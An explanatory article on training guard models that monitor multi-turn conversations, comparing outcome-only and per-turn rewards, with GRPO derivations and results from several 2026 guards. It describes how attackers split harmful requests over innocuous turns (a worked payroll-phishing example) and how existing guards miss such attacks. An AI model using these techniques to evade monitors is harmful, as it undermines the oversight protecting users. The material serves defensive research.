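# Turn-Level Rewards and Outcome-Only Rewards in Training Safety Classifiers

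## Safety classifiers for conversations and how reinforcement learning trains them

A guard model, also called a safety classifier or monitor, is a separate AI model that reads a conversation, or the actions of an AI agent, and decides whether to let them proceed. Developers place guards between users and assistants such as chatbots because the assistants' own training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. Most guards are language models, often far smaller than the models they monitor. Developers can train guards to reproduce labelled answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the guard makes decisions and the results are scored. A guard that follows a long conversation makes many decisions. Its developers can give one score to the whole series (outcome-only reward) or a score to each decision (turn-level process reward). Research groups published guards of both kinds in 2026,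 and the choice affects how early a guard steps in and how often it stops people who meant no harm.

### What a guard reads and returns

Older guards judge a single message, or a message and its reply. Meta's Llama Guard generates a verdict using a list of risk categories that its operator can change. According to *HazardAuditor* (2026), WildGuard separately judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the assistant refused. The guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) writes out its reasoning as well as its verdict.

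Judging a conversation is harder. Suppose a user asks an assistant how companies usually tell staff about a change of payroll provider, then asks for a short, friendly sample notice, and then for a version for a named firm, signed by its head of finance. The fourth message asks for a line telling staff to confirm their bank details through a link by Friday. Someone in the firm's personnel department might send all four messages as part of their ordinary work, but an outsider who sends them gets a fraudulent email. No single message gives grounds for a block, so a guard that reads them one at a time will probably pass all four. *Robust Critics* (2026) makes the general point that a single turn cannot show who is asking, since a harmful-looking request may come from a curious person and an innocuous one may begin an attack.

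Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured how much it helps an attacker to spread a harmful request over a conversation. They gave unguarded assistants the same harmful aims, either in one request or over a simulated conversation. From the single request to the conversation, the harm score rose from 9.85% to 86.36% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and from 0% to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

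An older guard model can miss attacks spread over several messages even when it is given the whole transcript. In *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 3 received the full history along with the newest exchange and still missed 99.8% of the harmful dialogues in the test set. Those dialogues came from an attack program that keeps each message innocuous, and the set includes only successful attacks, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary harmful traffic. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with other attacks. Warnings from Llama Guard 3 lowered the average attack success rate against GPT-4.1 only from 83.3% to 77.3%, though the guard could warn the assistant but not block it.

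A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, and the prefix is everything the guard can see when it decides at a given turn. In TurnGate, the guard that Shen and colleagues built, the prefix holds all earlier messages and the replies the user received, followed by the newest message and a draft reply the user has not yet seen. The guard answers Pass or Block. The draft matters because the right answer can depend on it. If the assistant's fourth draft in the payroll conversation advised sending staff to the firm's existing personnel system, there would be nothing to block, even though the user's messages would be the same.

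Other designs act at different points. TrajSafe, the monitor of Guo and colleagues, acts before the assistant has drafted anything and advises it, for example, to ask about the user's purpose or to refuse. For an agent, which carries out tasks by calling tools, the equivalent of a turn is a step, or one proposed action. The guard in *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reads the task, the access policy, part of the earlier record and the proposed action, then answers Continue, Ask or Stop before the action runs.

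### Why the moment of the block matters

Shen and colleagues define the closure turn, written $t^*$, as the first turn whose reply would give the user enough to carry out a harmful aim. In the payroll conversation, that is turn 4. A guard that lets turn 4 through has missed, and blocking at turn 5 is too late because the user already has the email.

A block at turn 2 would also stop the fraud, but the fraudster's conversation and the personnel officer's are still identical at that point, so a guard that blocks one blocks the other. Early blocks on harmful dialogues therefore tend to come with false positives, or blocks on benign ones, which users experience as over-refusal. The same problem arises with agents. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an agent handles personal data for a report that it has permission to write, and a guard that blocks the agent when the data first appears stops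 legitimate work.

The payroll example also shows a limit of the definition. The officer's conversation could match the fraudster's word for word through turn 4 too, and then no guard that reads only the text can classify both correctly. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem in their data by pairing harmful dialogues with benign ones that use the same vocabulary but have a safe goal. In deployment, someone has to decide whether it is worse to miss the fraudster or to flag the officer.

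Some researchers define the right time to interrupt as a range of turns. *PASTABench* (2026), a test of guards for agents, counts an interruption as optimal if it comes at or after the earliest sign of risk and before the turn that triggers the harm.

### Learning from labelled answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs paired with the answers a guard should give, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers more likely. According to *HazardAuditor*, most guards that write out their reasoning learn mainly by supervised methods.

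Supervised fine-tuning optimises over every token, so a long explanation can outweigh the one-word verdict. *HazardAuditor* gives this as a reason for optimising the decision directly. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) reports that heavy fine-tuning made its guard flag more harmless inputs as harmful, and adds a reinforcement learning stage to correct this. Guo and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also fine-tune first and then apply reinforcement learning.

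The second stage, reinforcement learning, does not always bring a clear benefit. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) found that it clearly helped a guard that explained before it classified, but gave no decisive advantage when the guard classified first. Classifying first is faster, and it was the arrangement the developers needed.

### Policy, reward, return and advantage

Reinforcement learning needs no written answer to copy, only a way to score what the guard produces. The guard's policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that turns a prefix into probabilities over possible outputs; $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A run is one sampled sequence of guard decisions over a conversation. A reward $R_t$ is a number attached to the decision at turn $t$, and the return from turn $t$ adds up the rewards from there to the last turn $T$:

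$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ they count in full.

Some conversations are so easy that nearly any guard scores well on them, so the raw return is a poor measure of how good a decision was. Training instead uses the advantage, which is how much better a decision scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the decision more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. The baseline should be the average return the policy could expect from that point. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second model to estimate it. This model is typically about as large as the policy and uses a lot of memory and computation.

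*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and many of the guards discussed here use it or a variant. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and takes their average score as the baseline. It maximises

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{j=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,j}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,j},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right]$$

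$$\text{with}\quad \hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},\qquad \rho_{i,j}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,j}\mid x,\,o_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,j}\mid x,\,o_{i,<j})}$$

Here $x$ is the input and $G$ is the number of outputs in the group (a $G$ without a subscript is not a return). The $i$-th output, $o_i$, has $|o_i|$ tokens, where $o_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token and $o_{i,<j}$ are the tokens before it. The output's score is $r_i$, and its advantage $\hat A_i$ is that score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The ratio $\rho_{i,j}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$, the slightly older policy that produced the samples. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and samples. The settings $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$, the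 reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ are used in two safeguards.

If three of four verdicts on the same input are correct and score 1, and the fourth scores 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct verdict then has an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one has about −1.73. If all four had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the scores would contribute nothing to the guard's training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many more samples per input than other methods because it depends on these differences in score. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

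Clipping discourages large jumps in the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the objective stops improving once a token with a positive advantage becomes 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled, or once a token with a negative advantage falls to 0.8 times its old probability. The penalty weighted by $\beta$ uses the KL divergence to measure how far the current policy has drifted from the reference model, which is usually the guard after supervised fine-tuning. Without such a penalty, the guard could learn odd behaviour that the scoring happens to favour.

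### Outcome-only reward and process reward

A guard that judges one message can only receive one score per output, but judging a conversation allows more than one way to assign reward. Outcome-only reward gives one score to a whole run or to a final verdict, and every decision that led to it shares that score. Turn-level process reward scores the guard's decision at each turn or step.

The distinction comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on the individual steps of a solution, using grade-school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) made the comparison on harder competition problems.

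The analogy with guards is imperfect because a clumsy step in a solution does little harm if the answer is right, whereas a guard's Pass at turn 2 affects the user at that turn, whatever happens later. A per-turn score for a guard therefore measures something the developer cares about directly.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions deserve the reward or penalty that followed. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, Zhang (2026) notes that under a single score, dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 get the same penalty as the call itself. Zhang also calls the single score a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter sequences. Many guarded conversations are short, and the plans behind Guo and colleagues' test conversations average four steps. So the trouble that single scores cause for agents across a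 hundred turns does not by itself show that they fail for guards.

### Labels, rewards and credit are separate choices

A developer can choose separately whether to label each turn, reward each turn, and pass credit between turns, but descriptions of guards often conflate these choices. A turn's label records the correct decision at that turn, while its reward scores the decision the guard sampled there. Passing credit between turns lets later events change how training treats an earlier decision.

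Suppose the guard passes all four turns of the payroll conversation. If the developer scores each turn, the guard gets +1 for a correct Pass and −3 for a miss. If the developer scores only the run as a whole, the guard gets −1. These numbers are invented.

| Turn | Label | Guard's decision | One score for the run | Reward per turn | Return, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | −1 | +1 | +1.375 |
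| 2 | Pass | Pass | −1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Block | Pass | −1 | −3 | −3 |

If the whole run gets one score, the three correct decisions receive the same penalty as the mistake. Separate rewards for each turn confine the penalty to turn 4. Returns include rewards from later turns, so part of the penalty carries back to earlier decisions, and the correct Pass at turn 3 has a negative return. With $\gamma = 1$, the first three returns would be 0, −1 and −2. Training then subtracts a baseline, so the sign of the update can differ from the sign in the table.

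A developer can label every turn without rewarding every turn or passing credit between turns. Kuo and colleagues had people annotate every turn of 2,177 dialogues, then trained their guard only by supervised fine-tuning, with no rewards. *StepGuard* (2026), a guard for agents, likewise uses safe and unsafe labels on each executed action for its initial fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues use labels and rewards at every step but pass no credit between steps. They compare a decision only with other decisions sampled at the same prefix, reasoning that a later miss should not count against an earlier, correct Continue.

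TurnGate has all three. Shen and colleagues pass credit back to earlier turns because a block ends the conversation and loses any useful turns that would have followed, while a run of lenient decisions can let risk build up. Both are good reasons, but the passes at turns 1 to 3 of the payroll conversation were right regardless of turn 4, which favours keeping credit local. A developer who keeps it local, however, has to add a penalty for the lost later turns to the reward for an early block by hand.

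TrajSafe labels and rewards whole conversations, not individual turns. Its training data mark each conversation's goal as benign or malicious, and each conversation receives a single score. Later turns affect how earlier decisions are trained through that score, but the score alone cannot show which decisions helped.

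## One reward for the whole conversation

### Guards that give one verdict

Outcome-only reward is simplest for a guard that judges a single exchange. The guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni* reads a user's request and the assistant's reply and labels each of the two as harmful or unharmful. Its reward is

$$R=\mathbb{I}_{\mathrm{fmt}}\,(R_{\mathrm{acc}}-R_{\mathrm{con}})$$

The format term $\mathbb{I}_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ is 1 if the output puts its reasoning and labels inside the required tags and 0 if it does not, so an output that software cannot parse earns nothing. The accuracy term $R_{\mathrm{acc}}$ gives 0.5 for each correct label. The conciseness penalty $R_{\mathrm{con}}$ applies only when both labels are correct:

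$$R_{\mathrm{con}}=\beta\tanh\left(\frac{\max(0,\;L-L_{\mathrm{target}})}{L_{\mathrm{target}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the output's length in tokens, $L_{\mathrm{target}}$ is 250, and $\beta$, the largest possible penalty, is 0.4. A fully correct output scores 1 at up to 250 tokens and about 0.70 at 500. Its score never falls below 0.6, while an output with only one correct label scores 0.5, so the guard can't raise its score by giving up a correct label for a shorter explanation.

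For the reinforcement learning stage, the developers sampled eight outputs per input from the fine-tuned guard. They kept only the inputs where some outputs were right and others wrong, because GRPO provides little training signal when a group's outputs have similar scores.

The gains in accuracy were small. For the three-billion-parameter guard, the F1 score (which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that were right) rose from 85.34% to 86.20% on requests and from 71.46% to 72.77% on replies. The average output shrank from 278 tokens to 177. Without the conciseness penalty, it stayed at about 280 tokens. Removing the penalty made almost no difference to the larger guard's accuracy.

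Training this guard does not require assigning credit between turns, because the guard produces a single output, which is scored immediately and affects no later turn. This would still be true if the guard ran at every turn of a conversation, provided that training still scored each verdict separately. A small version of the problem remains within the output, because its two labels share one reward. If one output labels the request correctly and the reply wrongly while the rest of its group gets both right, training makes every token of that output less likely, including the correct label.

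### TrajSafe's actions and reward

TrajSafe, Guo and colleagues' monitor, acts at every turn but receives a single score at the end of the conversation. At each turn it reads the user's newest message, the earlier messages and replies, and its own earlier feedback, then writes its reasoning, an instruction for the assistant and an explanation. The instructions follow a list of twelve actions in five families.

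| Family | Actions |
|---|---|
| Engage | Pass, with no feedback; add a safety fact or caveat |
| Probe | Ask what the request means; ask about the user's role or authority; ask where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | Answer in more general terms; give only the less risky part; answer in a way that is harder to misuse |
| Divert | Suggest a safer goal; route to a specialist; refuse but offer related help |
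| Hard refuse | Refuse with a brief explanation |

Every action except Pass counts as an intervention, so a one-line caveat counts as much as a refusal.

Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned a small open model on conversations from 100 scenarios, half malicious and half benign. Rarer actions hardly appeared in those conversations, so they replaced each intervention with one drawn at random and left the Pass decisions unchanged. This taught the monitor the format and the range of actions, but not which intervention to prefer. They then used reinforcement learning on 500 other scenarios with the same split. One language model played the user and another played the assistant, and training changed only the monitor.

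The reward for a finished conversation is

$$R=(1-\lambda)(1-h)+\lambda s$$

A separate classifier reads the whole conversation and gives it a harmfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The second term, $s$, depends on how often the monitor intervened, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the two terms count equally. For a conversation of $T$ turns with $n$ interventions,

$$s_{\text{benign}}=\begin{cases}1 & n=0\\ 0.3\,\dfrac{T-n}{T} & n>0\end{cases}\qquad s_{\text{malicious}}=\begin{cases}0 & n=0\\ 1 & n=1,2\\ \max\big(0,\,1-0.3(n-2)\big) & n>2\end{cases}$$

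On a malicious goal the monitor thus has a budget of two interventions, and each further one costs 0.3 of $s$. The reward function uses the label of the goal, which the monitor never sees. Some values for a five-turn conversation show how the terms combine:

| Goal | Interventions | $h$ | $s$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Benign | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Malicious | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
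| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Malicious | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Malicious | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Malicious | 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

If the assistant refuses a malicious user unaided and the monitor stays silent, the monitor scores 0.50. It gets the same score if it intervenes twice and fails to prevent any harm. The monitor arguably did better in the first case, since nothing needed correcting.

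The reward counts interventions regardless of the turn on which they occur. In the payroll conversation, the monitor scores 1 if it asks the fraudster about their role at turn 1 and the fraudster gives up. It also scores 1 if it passes three times and then steers the assistant away from the bank-details link at turn 4. An intervention at turn 5, after the fraudster has the email, still earns the full $s$, though the harmfulness score should then lower the total. The reward therefore discourages late intervention on malicious goals but does not penalize early intervention.

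The benign conversations give the monitor a reason to wait when it cannot yet tell whether a conversation is malicious, because any intervention on a benign one cuts the reward from 1 to less than 0.65. How well this works depends on how similar the two kinds of conversation are. Guo and colleagues took their malicious scenarios from two collections of harmful requests and their benign ones from a third collection, of harmless requests that look sensitive. They did not pair each malicious scenario with a similar benign one, which Shen and colleagues did for TurnGate. If the topic of the first message often reveals the user's goal, intervening early loses the monitor little reward in training but may do more harm to real users.

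Guo and colleagues describe one conversation in which the monitor seems to intervene at the right times. A parent alternates between asking for help hiding spyware on a teenager's phone and asking legitimate questions about parental controls. The monitor intervened on the two spyware requests, at turns 1 and 3, and let the other three turns through. But this is a single chosen example, and the evaluation doesn't measure whether the monitor intervened on the right turns.

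### Branching rollouts and the results

TrajSafe's training builds a tree of conversations for each scenario, whereas plain GRPO would sample 16 separate conversations and compare their scores. At each turn, the monitor writes two alternative pieces of feedback for the conversation so far, the assistant answers each, and both versions continue. The tree runs for at most five turns and keeps at most 16 branches, which form the group for GRPO. Each branch still receives one score for the whole conversation.

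Guo and colleagues tested the result on 132 malicious and 146 benign scenarios that they had kept out of training. The harm score is the share of malicious conversations in which the assistant produced harmful content, and over-refusal is the share of benign ones in which it refused unnecessarily. These are the figures with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant:

| Monitor | Harm score | Over-refusal | Turns with intervention, malicious | Turns with intervention, benign |
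|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.36% | 8.90% | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 40.91% | 15.07% | 70.45% | 22.62% |
| Plain GRPO | 20.45% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO with branching | 9.85% | 11.64% | 40.35% | 5.41% |

The full method reduced both harm and over-refusal compared with the fine-tuned monitor. The number of conversations with harmful outcomes fell from 54 to 13, and the number with unnecessary refusals fell from 22 to 17. With no monitor, 13 conversations had unnecessary refusals. Among existing guards, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the lowest harm rate, at 29.55%, but it raised over-refusal to 55.48%. The comparison is slightly unfair to existing guards, because their flags only added a fixed warning to the assistant's context. Even so, one score per conversation was enough to train a monitor that intervenes less often and more effectively.

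The test also used a different classifier to judge harm, a different model to play the user, and larger assistants than the one used in training. These differences make it less likely that the monitor had merely learned to exploit the classifier that rewarded it. On malicious scenarios adapted from AgentHarm, an independent set of harmful agent tasks, the harm score fell from 73.08% to 15.38%. Guo and colleagues report no over-refusal for that set.

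The comparison between plain GRPO and branching is harder to interpret. It changes the rollout but keeps the reward the same, so it cannot show whether scoring each turn would have worked better than scoring the whole conversation. The over-refusal figure for plain GRPO is also missing, and a monitor can lower harm simply by intervening more. With GPT-5-mini as the assistant, the harm scores were 5.30%, 3.03% and 0.76%, or seven, four and one conversations out of 132. These counts are small, so most of the evidence for branching comes from one other assistant. The fine-tuned monitor is also a weak starting point because its interventions were drawn at random, and some of the gain from reinforcement learning must come from undoing that.

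There is still good reason to expect branching to help. In plain GRPO, each of the 16 runs has its own feedback at turn 1, and a single outcome decides whether training encourages that feedback. The tree has only two pieces of feedback at turn 1, and each can lead to about eight of the 16 runs. If training counts the shared turn once for every run that passes through it, the credit for each piece of feedback reflects the average of about eight outcomes, so luck at later turns matters less. Turns near the end of the tree benefit less because fewer runs follow from them. StepSafe goes further and compares only decisions sampled at the same prefix.

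### Four runs of one harmful dialogue

A small example shows what a shared score does to individual decisions. Take a recorded harmful dialogue of four turns whose closure turn is turn 4, and a guard that answers only Pass or Block. A run earns 1 if it blocks exactly at turn 4 and 0 otherwise. (Even this outcome-only reward needs someone to label the closure turn.) GRPO samples four runs:

| Run | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Reward | Advantage at every turn |
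|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Block | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Pass | Block | – | – | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. All four runs had the same text at turn 1 and correctly passed, but training encourages that pass in run A and discourages it in the other three.

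This apparent fault disappears when the credit is summed across the group. The credit for passing at turn 1 is 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 − 0.58, or zero. The guard passed at turn 1 every time, so the group holds no information about whether passing was good, and the update correctly leaves that decision unchanged. The credit also points in the right direction at turns 2 and 4. At turn 2 the three passes total +0.58 and the block gets −0.58. At turn 4 the block gets +1.73 and the two passes total −1.15.

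At turn 3, three runs passed and none blocked, so the group has no alternative to compare passing with. The advantages of the three passes still add up to +0.58, which gives the guard a small push towards passing. Passing happens to be correct here, but the push comes from the baseline rather than from any evidence about turn 3. The three runs that reached turn 3 have an average reward of 1/3, and GRPO compares them with the average of all four runs, which is 1/4.

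The exact cancellation at turn 1 also depends on the guard giving one-word answers. If the guard wrote out its reasoning, the four runs would have different explanations at turn 1, and training would favour run A's wording over the others only because of what happened three turns later.

### Why the errors mostly average out

Over many samples, pushes of this kind tend to cancel. *PBSD* (2026), a paper on training search agents, writes out the gradient of GRPO for several turns. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, and treating each turn's output as one unit, it is

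$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\right]$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the output at turn $t$ of run $i$ and $h_{i,t}$ is the prefix. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that output more likely. The same advantage $\hat A_i$ multiplies every turn of the run, and *PBSD* calls the result a weak and noisy signal about any one turn.

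It is noisy, but it need not mislead. At any prefix $h$, the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

If every output at a given prefix received the same credit, the updates would cancel on average, because making one output more likely makes the others less likely. Any part of a run's score that does not depend on the decision at turn $t$ cancels in the same way, including the effects of earlier mistakes or an unusually easy conversation. On average, this leaves only the difference that the decision at turn $t$ makes to the expected score, which is what perfect credit assignment would have used.

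Using one reward for the whole conversation increases the variance of the gradient, meaning that each update strays further from the average one, so training needs more samples. Zhang notes that this variance grows with the number of turns that share a score, and estimates that over 100 turns the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a single-turn task.

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) argue that length matters less than the share of turns whose decisions can affect the outcome. They call a turn routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final scores. A turn-level method with perfect estimates gives routine turns exactly zero credit, whereas a shared score gives them zero only on average, so under a shared score each one adds noise and no signal. If $\rho$ is the share of turns that matter, the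 turn-level method's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$.

Pernot and Retault tested this in an artificial environment, a tree of doors in which they could set $\rho$ exactly. When one turn in 51 mattered, the turn-level gradient had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the shared one, and training with the shared score took about twice as many steps. When every turn mattered, the turn-level gradient's signal-to-noise ratio was still 2.3 times as high, but the two methods needed about the same number of steps. They ran no experiments on real language-model agents, and they describe their formula as an upper limit on what turn-level credit can gain.

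Guards probably sit at the favourable end of this scale. If a guard can end a conversation with Block, its decision matters at every turn, since even a block at turn 1 settles the score. TrajSafe is similar, because any intervention on a benign goal lowers its reward. Even if only one turn in four mattered, training with a shared score would need roughly 1.3 times as many steps, according to the curve that Pernot and Retault fitted to their training runs. Nobody has measured this for a guard, and written reasoning adds noise that the curve does not account for. Still, the argument gives little reason to expect a shared score to fail on short conversations.

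In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for dialogue. They train models for social conversations such as negotiations and compare GRPO with PPO, which uses a second model to supply a separate baseline at each turn. In their analysis, both methods estimate the same gradient, apart from its scale and a correction that shrinks as the group grows, but GRPO has extra variance because it uses one group average as the baseline for very different situations, as at turn 3 above. They therefore prefer PPO, though GRPO can still be better if PPO's second model makes large enough errors. Their version of GRPO standardises a reward at each turn and adds up the later ones, so it differs slightly from the shared score described here, but the reasoning about the baseline still applies.

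*RTPO* (2026), which proposes a way to stabilise the training of agents, appears to disagree. It argues that the advantage of a whole run is not a valid signal for any one turn. Runs that start from the same query can be in different situations by turn $k$, so their scores reflect how they got there as well as what they did next. This is true of any single run, but it is compatible with the averaging argument, because the part of the score inherited from earlier turns does not depend on the action at turn $k$. The disagreement is about how much averaging is practical during training. An agent may visit a given situation only once, and then nothing in the same batch offsets the inherited part.

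The objection in *RTPO* applies more strongly to TrajSafe than to TurnGate-style guards. When a TurnGate-style guard makes decisions on a recorded dialogue, the text at a given turn is the same in every run, so much of the cancelling happens within one group, as in the example. TrajSafe's feedback changes the assistant's reply and then the user's next message, so its runs diverge, though branching brings some of them back to a common starting point.

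### Where GRPO's normalisation changes the picture

The argument so far depends on the baseline being constant and nothing else distorting the scores. GRPO departs from this in several ways. The mildest is that it compares each run's score with a group average that includes that score. With a single score per run and no division by the standard deviation, this multiplies the average update by $1-1/G$, making it a quarter smaller for a group of four, and does not change its direction.

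*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size for each input. If one run in 16 succeeds, that success gets an advantage of about +3.87, whereas if half of them succeed, each success gets +1. Each success therefore has a larger effect on the parameters in dialogues where the guard rarely succeeds. All the turns of a run are scaled by the same factor, so the scaling changes the relative weight of dialogues but not how credit is divided between turns.

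Dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias when scores take many values, because the standard deviation is calculated from the same small group as the scores. The bias is clearest in groups of two, where the division leaves only the order, with +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower. Suppose one way of responding always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.6 four times in five and 0.1 the fifth time. Both average 0.5, but when a group contains one of each, the second scores higher four times in five, so training favours it. For a guard, that could mean favouring a habit that usually gets slightly more reward but occasionally lets serious harm through.

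The effect weakens as groups grow, and it disappears at routine turns when every score is 0 or 1, because two actions with the same average then have the same distribution. It therefore doesn't occur in the four-run example, but it can affect TrajSafe's graded reward, though only mildly with 16 runs. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related bias when training models to predict uncertain events. GRPO produced overconfident predictions with the division, but its updates were approximately unbiased without it. That finding is somewhat relevant to guards whose operators want a usable probability of harm as well as a verdict.

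*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies another distortion, which arises when training keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. In groups of two, without dividing by the standard deviation, a success should have an advantage of 0.9 on a dialogue where the guard succeeds one time in ten, but it gets 0.5 in every mixed group. If the guard succeeds nine times in ten, a success should get 0.1 but still gets 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. Without that division, the average advantages of a success over all groups, including those where both runs succeed and the advantage is zero, are 0.45 and 0.05, half the true values. The distortion therefore matters mainly when developers replace the uninformative groups with new mixed ones. A success still gets a positive advantage, and the distortion affects how strongly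 training responds to each dialogue more than which decisions it favours.

Dividing by length is the adjustment most likely to matter for guards. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the final reward to every turn and divides each run's contribution by its number of turns, so a turn in a short run counts for more. A guard controls how long its runs are, because a block ends them. In the four-run example, run C has two turns and the others have four. Dividing by length gives the pass at turn 1 a credit of +0.43 from run A, −0.14 each from B and D, and −0.29 from C. These credits no longer cancel but total −0.14, which discourages a correct decision. More samples will not remove this effect, because the short runs are always the ones where the guard blocked early.

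## Labelling the turn at which intervention becomes right

Turn-level rewards can penalize only the wrong decisions in a conversation, but only if someone has already determined the right decision at each turn. Knowing that the conversation was harmful is not enough, because most of its turns may have been fine. Developers have identified the turn at which intervention becomes right by asking a model whether the user now has enough to do harm, marking the key steps in a finished record, scripting the unsafe step in advance, and having people look for the first hazardous action.

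### Testing whether the user has enough

Shen and colleagues built the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset, or MTID, to train TurnGate. Its labels rest on a sufficiency test. Let $x_t$ be the prefix at turn $t$, including the draft reply, and let $g$ be the user's goal. $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)$ is 1 if the information in the prefix would allow a capable person to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn of a dialogue $\tau$ is the first turn that passes the test:

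$$t^*(\tau,g)=\min\big(\{t:\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\}\cup\{\infty\}\big)$$

If no turn passes, $t^*=\infty$.

The goals came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that use similar terms. Shen and colleagues kept goals related to chemistry or cybersecurity, 200 harmful and 200 benign in each field. For each goal, a simulated user held 20 conversations with an assistant, choosing each question based on the earlier replies. A judge model that could see the goal ran the sufficiency test after every reply. A harmful conversation ended as soon as it passed the test, and that turn became $t^*$. This produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations.

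The turn at which intervention becomes right, $t^*$, determines the label of every turn in a harmful dialogue. The correct answer is Pass before $t^*$ and Block at $t^*$. In a benign dialogue, the correct answer is Pass at every turn.

The judge chose among four grades: refusal, too vague to be useful, partial success and full success. Benign conversations had to reach the top grade of a parallel rubric. If the same cut-off applied to harmful conversations, a reply that gave the user most of what they needed still counted as a turn the classifier should let through.

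Shen and colleagues then had a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, repeat the test at $t^*$, and they verified that the conversation was still insufficient at $t^*-1$. Checking these two turns is enough in principle because information only accumulates. A user who did not have enough after turn 3 did not have enough after turn 2 either.

The test is less exact than the formula makes it look. The payroll conversation closes at turn 4 if the fraudster needs help with the line about bank details. But a capable fraudster who has the signed notice from turn 3 could add that line unaided, so closure arguably comes at turn 3 under the definition's "capable person" standard. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the point of sufficiency depends on what the attacker already knows and which model judges it, and they describe their labels as empirical estimates.

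The 20 dialogues for each goal are also not independent, because a vaguely worded goal can shift all 20 labels in the same direction. Shen and colleagues sensibly keep all the dialogues for one goal in the same split of the data, but this means the 1,200 harmful dialogues in the test set come from only 60 goals.

### Matching harmful cases with harmless ones

If a dataset contained only harmful dialogues about chemistry, a guard could learn to block chemistry. MTID includes benign dialogues to prevent this. In one, the user asks about the social patterns that sustain drug trafficking, then about family networks that span borders, and finally about blind spots in border enforcement. The right answer is Pass at all three turns.

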